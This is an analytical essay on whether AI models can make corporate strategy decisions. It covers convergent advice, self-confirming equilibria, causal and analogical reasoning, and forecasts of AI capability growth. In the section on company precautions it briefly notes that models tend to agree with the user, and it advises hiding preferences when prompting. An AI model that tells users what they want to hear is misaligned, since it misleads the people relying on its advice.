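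It is less clear whether more reasoning would weaken the preference for fashionable strategies. In the trendslop study, asking for pros and cons, which is a simple reasoning method, often made little difference. With longer reasoning, a model might stop recommending differentiation to a company it doesn't fit, or it might just produce more arguments for it. Testing models on paired cases like those of the pump maker would show which happens.

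### When every rival gets the same advice

Good advice can be useful to a firm without giving it an advantage. If a model shows every pump maker how to cut its stock of spare parts by a fifth, competition will probably force them to pass much of the saving on to customers. A firm would then need to follow the advice just to keep up with the others. *Beware the Agentic Convergence Trap* (van Esch, Cui and Black, 2026) warns that competitive advantages erode when companies use the same AI tools to inform their strategy.

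Shared advice can do more harm when the value of a strategy depends on how many firms choose it. Suppose three pump makers can each serve either the premium market, which yields $30 million of profit a year, or the standard market, which yields $18 million. Firms in the same market split its profit equally. If all three choose the premium market because a model correctly identified it as larger, they each earn $10 million. All three would earn more if one served the standard market instead, with that firm earning $18 million and the other two $15 million each.

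Buying from a different AI company may not solve the problem. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) ran a trading experiment that gave seven models the same 64 market situations. They compared the part of each model's trades not explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value. More capable models were more alike in this part of their trading, and models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies.

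The comparison covers only 21 pairs of models, and each model appears in six of them, so the pairs provide less evidence than 21 independent ones would. Trading is also much simpler than corporate strategy, but the experiment shows why shared judgement can be dangerous. In simulated markets with accurate information, language models brought prices closer to true values. When all of them read the same misleading commentary, pricing errors grew to five to seven times those in a market without language models.

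### A market in which machines choose every strategy

Neshenko and Ryall (2026), in *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, used a mathematical model to work out what would happen if every firm in a market let an AI choose its strategy. Each firm has its own private AI, and the AIs don't communicate, so the result doesn't depend on rivals getting the same advice. The main assumptions are:

- Each AI chooses from a fixed list of business models. The list may have trillions of entries, including many that no firm has ever tried.
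- The AI forecasts results over a limited number of periods and picks the business model with the best forecast.
- It learns only from the results of the business models that its own firm uses.
- The theories it considers include one that correctly predicts what the firm will observe.
- The underlying rules of the market don't change.

Neshenko and Ryall prove that the forecasts eventually become almost perfectly accurate for the business models in use, and that each AI then makes the best choice given its forecasts. But its forecasts for untried business models can stay wrong forever, because it never gets evidence against them. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium.

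In their example, two firms decide how much to produce. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. Each AI initially estimates a profit of 837 from making 22.5 units and 778 from making 30, so both make 22.5. Ignoring the example's random noise, the price is then 55, and each firm earns 22.5 × 45, or about 1,013. A firm that switched to 30 units while its rival stayed at 22.5 would earn 1,125. Neither AI ever tries this, because making 22.5 units keeps earning more than it initially estimated. The firms do well, but customers pay 55 instead of the 40 they would have paid if both firms had made 30 units.

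Innovation doesn't stop completely in this equilibrium. A pump maker whose business model is developing better pumps would keep launching them. But if its AI wrongly forecast that charging customers per hour of pumping would lose money, the firm might never try it. The same AI might earlier have found strategies new to the industry, since the list includes untried combinations of familiar elements.

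A manager can restart the search by adding a business model that wasn't on the AI's list. Neshenko and Ryall show that this is worth trying only if

*ηδᵈ*(2*ω* − 1)*s*/(1 − *δ*) > *K* + *η*(1 − *δᵈ*)*V*

Here *η* is the chance of finding a better business model, *s* is what it would save each year, and *ω* is the chance that the market returns to high profits afterwards instead of falling into a price war. A dollar next year is worth *δ* dollars today, and the market takes *d* years to settle. *V* is the value of carrying on as before, and *K* combines the cost of the search with the expected cost of the disruption.

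Suppose the pump maker has a 50% chance of finding a way to save $3 million a year, and an 80% chance that high profits return after two years. If *δ* is 0.9 and *K* is $2 million, the left side is about $7.3 million. The right side rises with the value of carrying on, so a firm that is doing well has less reason to look for something new. When carrying on is worth $50 million, the right side is about $6.8 million, and the search is worthwhile. At $100 million, it is $11.5 million, and the manager should leave things alone.

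The formula is rough. It assumes the firm earns nothing while the market settles, which overstates the cost of the search. It also assumes a price war would cost the firm only as much each year as the new business model would have saved, which understates the risk.

The most important assumption is probably that the market's rules never change. New technologies and changes in taste would make old forecasts fail and force the AIs to learn again. Real firms can also learn from each other, so a pump maker would notice if a competitor succeeded with hourly charges. Neshenko and Ryall expect that new entrants could upset a comfortable market. They point out that human managers can get stuck in the same way when they learn only from the results of their own choices.

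They also assume that people can sense when a list of options is incomplete and that present AI systems can't. Much of the research they cite for this difference dates from 2023 or earlier, so it is weak evidence about current models. They leave open whether the human advantage will last.

### Private data and better questions

A common reply to the worry about rivals is that advantage will shift to things competitors don't have, such as private data and a better framing of the question. The pump maker may know from its repair records which customers lose the most money when a pump fails, which its competitors' models can't use. *Beyond Black Boxes* argues that designing and using an AI system well can also be a source of advantage. Its example is Aristotle, a system of several AI agents that helps strategists make decisions based on a theory of their business.

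Private data will help only if the model responds to it, and the trendslop study gives some reason to doubt that it will. Park (2026), of the Bank for International Settlements, also questions the common assumption that better prompts or access to a firm's own documents will fix a supplier's model when its output conflicts with the firm's goals. But a general description of a company is much weaker evidence than a decisive private fact. Learning that customers will pay only $20 more for a quieter pump should change a competent model's advice far more than learning that the firm is large.

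The question a firm asks a model can matter as much as the data it provides. If the pump maker asks whether to differentiate or cut costs, the model may never suggest renting pumps out. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes a randomised trial that tested whether giving 305 MBA students a model's help while they were still defining a problem changed the options they considered. Models increased the number of options but, judging by the paper's title, with some loss of focus. A firm that lets a model define its problem, when its rivals use the same model, may therefore give up one of the few advantages it had.

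Good judgement also helps less when the options are similar. *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (2026) describes a simulated industry in which the gain from evaluating ten candidates instead of one was more than 20 times as large when the firms were diverse as when they were similar. If models push a whole industry towards the same few strategies, even an excellent manager will have little to choose from.

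### What a company can do about it

Romasanta and colleagues recommend using models to widen the range of options and leaving the decision to people. Their most practical suggestion is to ask for the strongest case for the unfashionable option. The pump maker could ask for the best argument for a cheap standard pump in one conversation and for a premium pump in another, without revealing which it prefers, since models tend to agree with the user. If the model recommends doing both, the board should take this as a warning and ask for the risks and benefits of each option separately.

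These precautions take little effort, but they probably won't make the model's own recommendation more reliable, because better prompts had little effect on what the models chose. A model can also write a persuasive case for a bad strategy, so the board will benefit most from turning each argument into claims it can check. If the case for the premium pump assumes customers will pay $60 more for less noise, the firm can offer the pump to a few of them at that price before it rebuilds the factory.

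## The objection that models lack context and causal understanding

A model's advice may be generic because the company gave it too little information. Some critics argue that even with all the company's information, a model would fail at the most important strategic decisions because it has never worked there and doesn't understand cause and effect. They are right that a model often lacks knowledge the company's managers have. But their strongest claim, that models can't come up with anything truly new, no longer fits the evidence from mathematics. Nobody has yet shown whether models can come up with truly new ideas in strategy.

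### Three things called "context"

Suppose the pump maker is considering charging factories for each hour of pumping instead of selling them pumps. It would own the pumps and pay for repairs. Critics who say a model lacks the context to judge this plan may mean any of three things.

Sometimes the model lacks facts that are in the company's files, such as the repair costs for each customer or a clause in an old contract that forbids price changes. Access to the files would mostly solve this problem, and a longer memory would keep the facts available for the next decision. The model also has to notice when something important is missing. In her essay for the debate *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman cites research showing that models are good at finding a detail buried in a long document but surprisingly poor at spotting missing information. Better reasoning might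 help. But more facts help only if the model uses them, and in the trendslop study a fuller description of the company barely changed the advice.

Other knowledge exists only in people's heads. A service engineer may be able to tell from a pump's sound that it will soon fail, without being able to explain how they know. Researchers call this tacit knowledge, and a model can't get it from the company's files. Mari Sako argues in the same debate that neither the rules of older expert systems nor machine learning has fully captured such know-how. A company can sometimes turn it into data, though. If the pump maker recorded the sound of its pumps and noted which ones failed, a program might learn to predict failures as well as the engineer does. It would be much harder to record what matters in an acquisition, such as which of the competitor's managers the engineers trust.

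Finally, some of the necessary information doesn't exist yet. Factories that no longer pay for repairs may treat the pumps less carefully, but nobody knows how much less, because the company has never charged by the hour. A better reasoner can predict this problem and suggest a way to measure it, but the company would have to run a trial to learn how large the effect is.

| What the model lacks | More data access | Longer memory | Better reasoning |
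|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the firm's files | Supplies most of them | Keeps them for later decisions | Helps the model notice gaps |
| Know-how nobody has written down | Helps only if the firm records it first | Can build up experience from results | Helps little |
| Facts that don't exist yet | Doesn't help | Helps only after a trial | Can suggest what to test |

Companies hire chief executives from other industries, who start with the same gaps. But a new executive can walk around the factory and have lunch with the engineers. The sociologist James Evans argues that people are still better than models at picking up subtle cues that you have to be there to notice.

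### The argument from powered flight

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, are concerned with the facts that don't exist yet. Their case against models has four steps:

1. Language models learn from past text, and their answers reflect what that text contains most often.
2. New knowledge and new value come from theories that contradict the existing evidence.
3. People can believe such a theory and run experiments that produce new evidence for it.
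4. Models have no way of doing this, so they can't originate such strategies.

Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds, and that even turkeys and bustards had trouble taking off. He concluded that people would never fly. Lord Kelvin, then president of the Royal Society, also called heavier-than-air flying machines impossible. The aviation pioneer Otto Lilienthal died attempting to fly in 1896. In 1903 Samuel Langley's machine failed in front of a large audience, and the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure.

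According to Felin and Holweg, the Wright brothers succeeded because they had a better theory of what flying required. LeConte had looked at the weight of birds, but the Wrights broke flight down into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering, so they knew what data they needed and which experiments to run.

The pump maker's equivalent might be the theory that factories care more about avoiding stoppages than about owning pumps. Its sales records can't confirm this, because every past customer bought a pump. But the theory suggests an experiment in which the company offers hourly charges to a few factories and sees how many accept.

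### How well the argument holds up

Some evidence suggests that tools trained on past data steer people away from new ideas. In his debate essay, Felin cites a 2025 study by Bonelli of venture capitalists who adopted machine learning and similar tools. These investors chose more start-ups that resembled past successes and were less likely to back the unusual ventures that became rare, major successes. This is a serious warning for investors in new businesses, but the tools studied included various kinds of predictive analytics, so the result may not apply to today's language models. In the Kickstarter tournament, the best model did pick the biggest winners.

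Felin and Holweg also imagine a language model trained on everything written by 1633, the year of Galileo's trial. They argue that it would call Galileo's view delusional, because most of those texts put the Earth at the centre of the universe. The Vatican Observatory's *Galileo Condemned by AI* compares this with the human verdict of the time, that the view was "foolish and absurd in philosophy". LeConte and Kelvin were also human experts, so these stories are a reason to doubt most experts as well as models. A few people are right when most experts are wrong, but it is hard to tell them apart in advance from the many whose unpopular theories are wrong. Felin and Holweg acknowledge that they chose flight as an example because the unpopular belief turned out to be right.

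Researchers could now run a version of the 1633 test. Felin describes Ranke-4B, a set of models that a team at the University of Zurich trained only on text written before set cut-off dates, which range from 1913 to 1946. He concludes that such models can only summarise the dominant beliefs of their time. But his essay reports no experiment that supports this, and a failure by such small models would be weak evidence about the best ones.

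The argument also wrongly assumes that testing a theory requires believing it. Felin and Holweg write that no one who followed the evidence rationally should have believed in powered flight. But an investor who gave it a 1% chance of success could sensibly have paid $1 million for an attempt if success would be worth more than $100 million. A model that follows the evidence could likewise recommend testing a theory it didn't believe, though it would first have to think of the theory.

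Felin and Holweg claim that models can't generate new knowledge except by a random fluke. They were describing the models of 2024, and they allow in a footnote that future systems might replicate the reasoning they consider human. Models have since generated new knowledge in mathematics. In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to programs and an automatic test picks out the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices (tables of numbers) with complex numbers as entries in 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied to the matrices block by block, needs 49, so AlphaEvolve did more than repeat the familiar answer in its training text.

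A computer can check such a method immediately, so AlphaEvolve could try many ideas and discard the failures. The pump maker might need three years to find out whether hourly charging works, and it can't try a thousand pricing plans. AlphaEvolve's result is good evidence that systems built on language models can go beyond their training text, but much weaker evidence that a model could tell a good new strategy from a bad one.

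### Why common ideas might crowd out rare ones

*Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026) explains in more detail why original strategies might be hard for a model. When a model predicts the next word, it gives higher probabilities to words that often followed similar text in training. If an unusual plan has five steps, and the model gives each step a 5% chance once it has written the previous ones, it would write the whole plan about once in three million attempts.

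These probabilities depend on the prompt, so unusual steps become more likely if the pump maker asks for plans that break the industry's rules. McBride doubts that prompting is enough, because the training text contains a great deal about the consensus and nothing about a truly new idea.

The best evidence for the effect comes from simple tests by McCoy and colleagues in 2023. They asked models to decode messages in which each letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The models could handle a shift of 13 places, which is common online, but failed with shifts of two or eight, although the rule is the same. The models also gave the right birthday for 99% of very famous people but only about 23% of obscure ones, so a strategist should be careful when asking a model about a little-known competitor. But these tests predate reasoning models, which can work through a cipher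 letter by letter.

McBride's main business example is the first iPhone, released in 2007. Most of the industry believed a phone needed physical keys, a removable battery, a simple operating system, a plastic screen and a fast 3G connection. Apple rejected all five beliefs. According to McBride, a model that favours common ideas could never have proposed Apple's design.

The iPhone example has the same weakness as the powered flight example, since McBride chose it knowing that the phone had succeeded. The industry was also arguably right about 3G, which Apple added the following year. Apple had left it out because the chips of the time took up too much space and power, so the omission was an ordinary engineering compromise rather than a sign of foresight.

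McBride considers most strategic tasks to be within models' range, including summarising evidence, applying standard frameworks and suggesting simple strategies. He considers causal reasoning, long-range planning and ideas that contradict several accepted facts to be beyond it. But that range is growing. On an early test of finding the best explanation for puzzling events, models' scores rose from about 45% in 2020 to about 72% in 2025, compared with 96% for people.

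McBride has no test results for the far end of the scale because, as he points out, no benchmark measures whether a person or a machine can generate truly original strategies. He bases his conclusion there on how models work, and the same reasoning led him to conclude that they can't make scientific breakthroughs. The matrix multiplication result, though a modest advance, is evidence against that conclusion about science, so his claim about strategy also deserves somewhat less confidence.

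### When nobody knows the odds

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't. The pump maker has repaired thousands of pumps, so it knows how often they fail, but it has no comparable record of factories accepting or refusing hourly charges. Csaszar and colleagues describe the critics' view that under such uncertainty the hard part is deciding how to think about the problem, which happens before a model has anything to calculate.

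A model will usually give a probability when asked. If it puts the chance of success at 35%, the board may mistake this for a measurement, though it is closer to an educated guess. A manager's estimate would have the same problem.

But the board may not need a precise probability. Suppose a full launch of hourly charging would gain $20 million if customers accept it and lose $10 million if they don't. If the unknown chance of acceptance is *p*, the average result in millions of dollars is

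20*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 10

The company could instead spend $1 million on a trial with a few factories and launch only if the trial succeeds. If the trial is always accurate, the average result is 20*p* − 1. This is better than doing nothing when *p* is above 5%, and better than launching immediately when *p* is below 90%. Board members can therefore agree to run the trial even if their estimates of *p* differ widely within that range.

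Real trials are less reliable than this, and they may alert competitors. Some decisions can't be tested first. The pump maker can't buy its competitor, merge the two sales forces for a month and then undo everything. Unknown odds are a much bigger problem in such cases, for people as well as models.

### Choosing the problem

In that calculation, someone had already decided that hourly charging was worth considering. Sako sees the need to formulate the problem as the main difference between doing strategy and passing an exam, where the problem is given.

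Sako also draws on the economist Daron Acemoglu's distinction between tasks that are easy and hard for AI to learn. A task is easy when it has a simple link between an action and a reliably measurable result, and hard when the right action depends on many circumstances or the problem requires a new solution. For example, a price cut might win customers for one pump maker and start a ruinous price war for another. For this reason, Sako expects professional judgement, meaning an informed decision in a specific situation, to remain a human strength.

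Hullman emphasises that a firm's goals can change while it works on a strategy. The pump maker might start out seeking higher profits, then realise it would prefer a steadier income. A model that optimised for the original goal would then be solving the wrong problem. Hullman acknowledges that models can help managers find gaps in a vague problem description, but she thinks people need to check that the assumptions at each step still match what the firm wants.

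Current models may be poor at finding problems worth solving, but that could change, and neither essay reports a direct comparison with managers. This limitation is easy to confuse with the separate question of what the firm should want. A more capable model could explain the consequences of choosing steady income over high profits, but the owners would still have to decide which they prefer.

### Can a model decide well without understanding causes?

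According to Hullman, models are better at recognising that one event tends to come before another than at working out causes in an unfamiliar setting. They can also define a concept correctly and then fail to apply it. Suppose a pump maker's customers with a service contract have one breakdown a year and those without have five. The contracts may prevent breakdowns, or careful customers may be the ones who buy them. A model might explain that correlation isn't causation and still advise the pump maker to give every customer a contract.

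One reply is that machines have often done well without reasoning the way people do. The introductory essay to the special issue, *Can AI Do Strategy?*, gives speech recognition and games as examples. Fred Jelinek, who ran IBM's speech recognition lab, reportedly joked that his system improved whenever he fired a linguist. In the debate, Csaszar makes a similar point about dishwashers, which clean plates differently from people.

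These successes depended on clear scores and plenty of feedback. The essay acknowledges that in strategy, competitors react and conditions change, so avoiding serious mistakes may require understanding causes. In the service contract example, a program that has learned only the correlation will predict breakdowns well as long as the same kinds of customers buy contracts. But suppose the contracts have no effect, half of all customers are careless, and the company gives everyone a contract. The program would predict one breakdown a year per customer, but the actual average would be three.

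An experiment can fill this gap. If the company chose 200 customers at random and gave half of them contracts, it would learn the effect of the contracts without anyone having to reason it out. A model could propose and analyse such an experiment. Experiments work well for repeated decisions about many customers, but a company can't randomise a decision it makes only once.

Karim Lakhani, another participant in the debate, argues that models should be compared with real experts, not with a perfect causal reasoner. He cites a study in which experienced dentists missed about 49% of cavities and saw cavities in about 31% of the cases where there were none. He also says that executives rarely apply pure causal logic when they make strategy. His argument usefully corrects an idealised picture of managers. But dentists have many patients and researchers can check their diagnoses, whereas nobody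 has comparable error rates for executives choosing a business model.

### Finding the right analogy

When a firm has no data about a new plan, its managers often look for a similar case elsewhere. This kind of reasoning belongs to the third level of the causal ladder, and it is one of the few parts of the objection that researchers have tested directly. Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam (2026), in *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, give the example of a drone maker that wants to charge by the flight hour. Rolls-Royce's practice of charging for jet engines by the hour is a much better match than the obvious analogy, razors and blades, and would also suit the pump maker. Razors and blades do combine a durable product with regular payments, but razor companies profit from selling blades, while the drone maker would have to pay for spare parts itself.

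Two measures describe how well someone chooses analogies:

precision = valid analogies accepted / all analogies accepted

recall = valid analogies accepted / all valid analogies available

Suppose the pump maker has 20 possible analogies for hourly charging, and five of them fit. A manager accepts three, two of which fit, so the manager's precision is 2/3, or 67%, and recall is 2/5, or 40%. A model accepts ten, including all five that fit, so its recall is 100% but its precision is 50%.

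Sen and colleagues found a similar pattern. They gave 199 business students and eight language models two stories, then a business problem that one of the stories could help solve. In one story, a doctor treats a tumour with several weak beams that meet at the target, which suggests how to get supplies to a factory. The other story, about dolphins, applies to a problem about staff training. It illustrates survivorship bias, the mistake of learning only from the cases that survive.

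Without a hint, 13 of the 59 students with the training problem reported using the dolphin story, a recall of 22%. None of the 48 students with the factory problem did, so precision was 100%. The radiation story was harder to apply. Three of the 48 students with the factory problem used it correctly, and four of the 59 with the training problem used it wrongly, for a recall of 6% and a precision of 43%.

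The researchers told some participants that one of the stories could help. With this hint, the students' precision was between 70% and 75% and their recall between 20% and 40%. Most models had a recall of about 100%, but they accepted more false analogies than the students did. Reasoning models came close to the students' precision and solved the problems in at least 60% of trials. With the hint, only 4 of 46 students solved the factory problem and 17 of 46 solved the training problem.

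Models miss few valid analogies only when someone has told them to look. Without the hint, most models had a recall near zero. The high recall may also be partly inflated, because the researchers asked the models afterwards which story they had used, and the question itself may prompt a model to name one. Csaszar and colleagues cite the study as showing that models outperform people at matching analogies. That fits the models' recall and their solutions, but not their precision.

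The reasoning models' mistakes could be hard for a board to catch. Some models reasoned from splitting a beam to the idea that each department needs its own training programme, which is sensible but misses the survivorship bias in the problem. Accepting a false analogy can be very expensive. Kodak treated digital images as if they were film, and Blockbuster saw Netflix as just another way to distribute DVDs.

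The participants were students, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers also decided in advance which analogy was right, while real analogies usually fit in some ways and not in others. Newer models may well be more precise, since the reasoning models in the study were already close to the students.

### Decisions the objection still covers

Most strategic decisions require less invention than the aeroplane did. Lakhani argues that most strategy combines existing ideas in new ways, and that even the Wright brothers built on 30 years of earlier research. If the pump maker is choosing between Mexico and Poland, the model mainly lacks facts that the company could give it or pay someone to collect. In that case, the objection is a reason to prepare better rather than to ignore the model.

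The objection is stronger when the result depends on know-how that nobody has recorded. Buying the competitor is an example, because much depends on whether the two firms' engineers can work together. A manager who has dealt with the competitor for 20 years may know things about it that would change the model's recommendation. But managers can be wrong about people, so the company should ask what the manager has seen and check it where possible.

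The objection is strongest for decisions to enter a new kind of business that the company can't test on a small scale. Such decisions are rare, but they may account for a large share of the profits of the most successful companies. There is very little evidence on whether a model would get them right, and the company might have to commit most of its money before it found out.

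## How soon: what "within a few years" rests on

Most of these objections concern existing models, but people who expect models to overtake human strategists within a few years rely mainly on how fast the models are improving. The evidence of rapid improvement is strong for work that someone can check quickly and weaker for tasks that need judgement. For strategies that take five years to play out, nobody can finish testing today's models before 2031.

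### A forecast that could turn out wrong

"Within a few years" has no date, and "strategy" covers everything from ranking acquisitions to running a company, so almost no result could refute the forecast as it stands. A testable version has to name the tasks, the people the model must beat and a deadline. One possibility is:

*By the end of 2028, the best publicly available AI system will be better than experienced executives at predicting which of two real business commitments does better over the following year.*

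The commitments could be two acquisitions or two new factories. The executives would be people who have made such decisions themselves. They would get the same documents as the model, several days to study them and enough pay to make them try. They would be a much harder baseline than the managers in the Kickstarter tournament, who spent about 15 minutes on the task.

Suppose the model picks correctly in 65% of pairs and the executives in 55%, and they disagree on 30% of the pairs. The test would need about 230 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because the results take a year, the forecasts would have to be on record by the end of 2027.

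Whether a model can beat the best strategists is harder to test, because strategy has no ratings like those in chess to identify them. Csaszar, quoted by the University of Michigan, doesn't claim that strategy has had its "chess moment". Testing whether a model can do the whole job would mean letting it run real companies for years and comparing them with similar ones.

### Ability and adoption have different dates

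The forecast above gives a date for what models can do, but companies may start following their strategic advice much later. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

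Companies may also adopt models too early. A strategic plan from a model costs very little and reads well, so a pump maker might follow one long before anyone has shown that the model chooses better than its managers. Sales of AI strategy tools are therefore poor evidence of how good their advice is.

### Freelance projects and longer tasks

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents, which are models that can use software and work through many steps, on real paid freelance projects. It measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), the paper that introduced the test, reported a best score of 2.5%. In November 2026 the best score was Claude Fable 5.2's 41.3%, according to Anthropic's product page for the model, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%, so roughly half of the year's gain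 came with one release.

Anthropic sells the model it scored, but a rise this large is unlikely to be an artefact. The agent still falls short of the professional on most projects. Unlike a decision to buy a competitor, a freelance project also comes with a brief, and the client can inspect the finished work straight away.

The non-profit METR measures progress by the length of the tasks models can finish. It times skilled people on each task to determine its length, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success at each length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and models usually finish them several times faster than people do.

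METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 131 days since 2023. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

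The forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow about 100-fold in two years, from one working week to about two working years. At the older rate of one doubling every 196 days, it would grow about 13-fold, to roughly three months.

The growth rate seems more trustworthy than the horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

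A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for models than two-minute tasks, but that above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, so the more recent growth is more impressive.

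Even forecasters who follow this trend closely have underestimated it. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after a new model had raised the estimate from about five hours to 12, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast had been much too conservative. A working week is about 40 hours, so the November figure is already near the top of her range, although METR had changed the set of tasks by then.

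### Weaker results on real work and judgement

METR's older tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. METR warns that most paid work is messier and that models do worse on messier tasks.

Results from inside AI companies are much less impressive. Working without human help, OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), an article about OpenAI's November follow-up to its September report. This suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours on the company's own research, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks.

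The gap looks larger still at a higher standard of reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) compared the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. Faisal's summary puts these lengths inside the companies at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI after an adjustment. Naam found that estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's, and that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart would imply.

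Naam had to estimate the METR figures from another measure of ability, and some of the tasks employees assign may be impossible. But only very large errors would close a gap this size. A board that reads about week-long tasks should expect much less from a model working with the organization's own untidy files.

METR's update also included a few tasks that depend on judgement, which are closer to strategy. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In another task, they had to design new tests of AI systems for METR's staff to use, and the staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, newer models such as Opus 5.5 have reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. So judgement seems to be improving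 too, but there are too few of these tasks to tell how fast.

### Could progress speed up?

Some researchers expect AI progress to speed up because AI now does part of the work of developing better AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities at the company were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. These figures come from Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. AI's own contribution probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

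In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but took no part in the study. Outsiders can't check much of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

If Cotra's extrapolation is even roughly right, progress will be faster than the trends above imply, and models might surpass executives at strategy well before 2028. But faster AI research doesn't make customers decide sooner whether to renew a contract, so a company could have a model that is brilliant at strategy for years before it had the results to prove it.

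### Who expects what, and when

The best-known forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which forecasters define in different ways. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He defines Minimal AGI as an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. A typical person can't run an industrial pump company, so Legg could be right and models could still lose to experienced executives.

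Another DeepMind co-founder, Demis Hassabis, sets a higher standard. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, by which he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. He proposes an "Einstein Test," in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to work out general relativity. A system that passed would answer much of Felin and Holweg's objection about original theories, though there are better ways to check a theory in physics than in business.

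Sam Altman's prediction that an AI will run OpenAI better than he does is the most relevant to strategic decision-making, but he gives no date beyond "someday". OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that is a narrower job, and the AI would work under human supervision.

All three men lead or helped found companies that benefit when investors and customers expect rapid progress, which is a reason to treat their forecasts with caution. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, while AI experts, and especially superforecasters and the public, had underestimated progress. Things the leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Stretching Hassabis's forecast in the same way would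 give a range of two to nine years. Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility.

Many researchers have doubted that current methods will lead to AGI. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve it. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning test, argued in 2024 that the industry's focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years. Both opinions predate most of the progress described above, and the survey question was about whether current approaches would work rather than when AGI would arrive. Naam's data from inside the companies are now a better reason to expect a longer wait.

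### From general progress to strategy

The Kickstarter tournament suggests that some of this progress carries over to strategy, since models with higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam tended to rank the projects better. GPT-5 scored 27% on that exam at high effort, while Anthropic reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. But nobody has checked whether foresight keeps improving at scores this far above the tournament's range. It can't improve indefinitely, because a campaign's success depends partly on luck.

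Results from the Back Bay simulation suggest the opposite. Allen and McDonald found that, among earlier models, those with higher scores on tests in other fields also did better in the simulation, but among the latest models this relationship levelled off or even reversed. They suggest that developers may have been optimising models for other tests in ways that harmed forward-looking strategic reasoning. This is a reasonable worry, though the apparent decline depended partly on how the simulation scored and fired its players.

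A more general reason for doubt is that strategy provides little quick, clear feedback for training models. Newsroom America notes the same problem in choosing a new research direction. Models will therefore probably improve more slowly at strategy than at coding, and a forecast that extends the coding trend is likely to give too early a date.

### Scoring a five-year strategy

Suppose the pump maker decides at the end of 2026 how to enter Mexico. It can sell through a local distributor or build its own factory there. The table shows each plan's total profit since the decision, in millions of dollars.

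| At the end of | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2 | −10 |
| 2028 | 4 | −12 |
| 2029 | 6 | −6 |
| 2030 | 8 | 6 |
| 2031 | 10 | 20 |

A model that recommended the factory would be giving the better advice, but that advice would look wrong every year until 2031. By then the company would probably have replaced the model several times. A five-year test ending today would have scored a model from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out.

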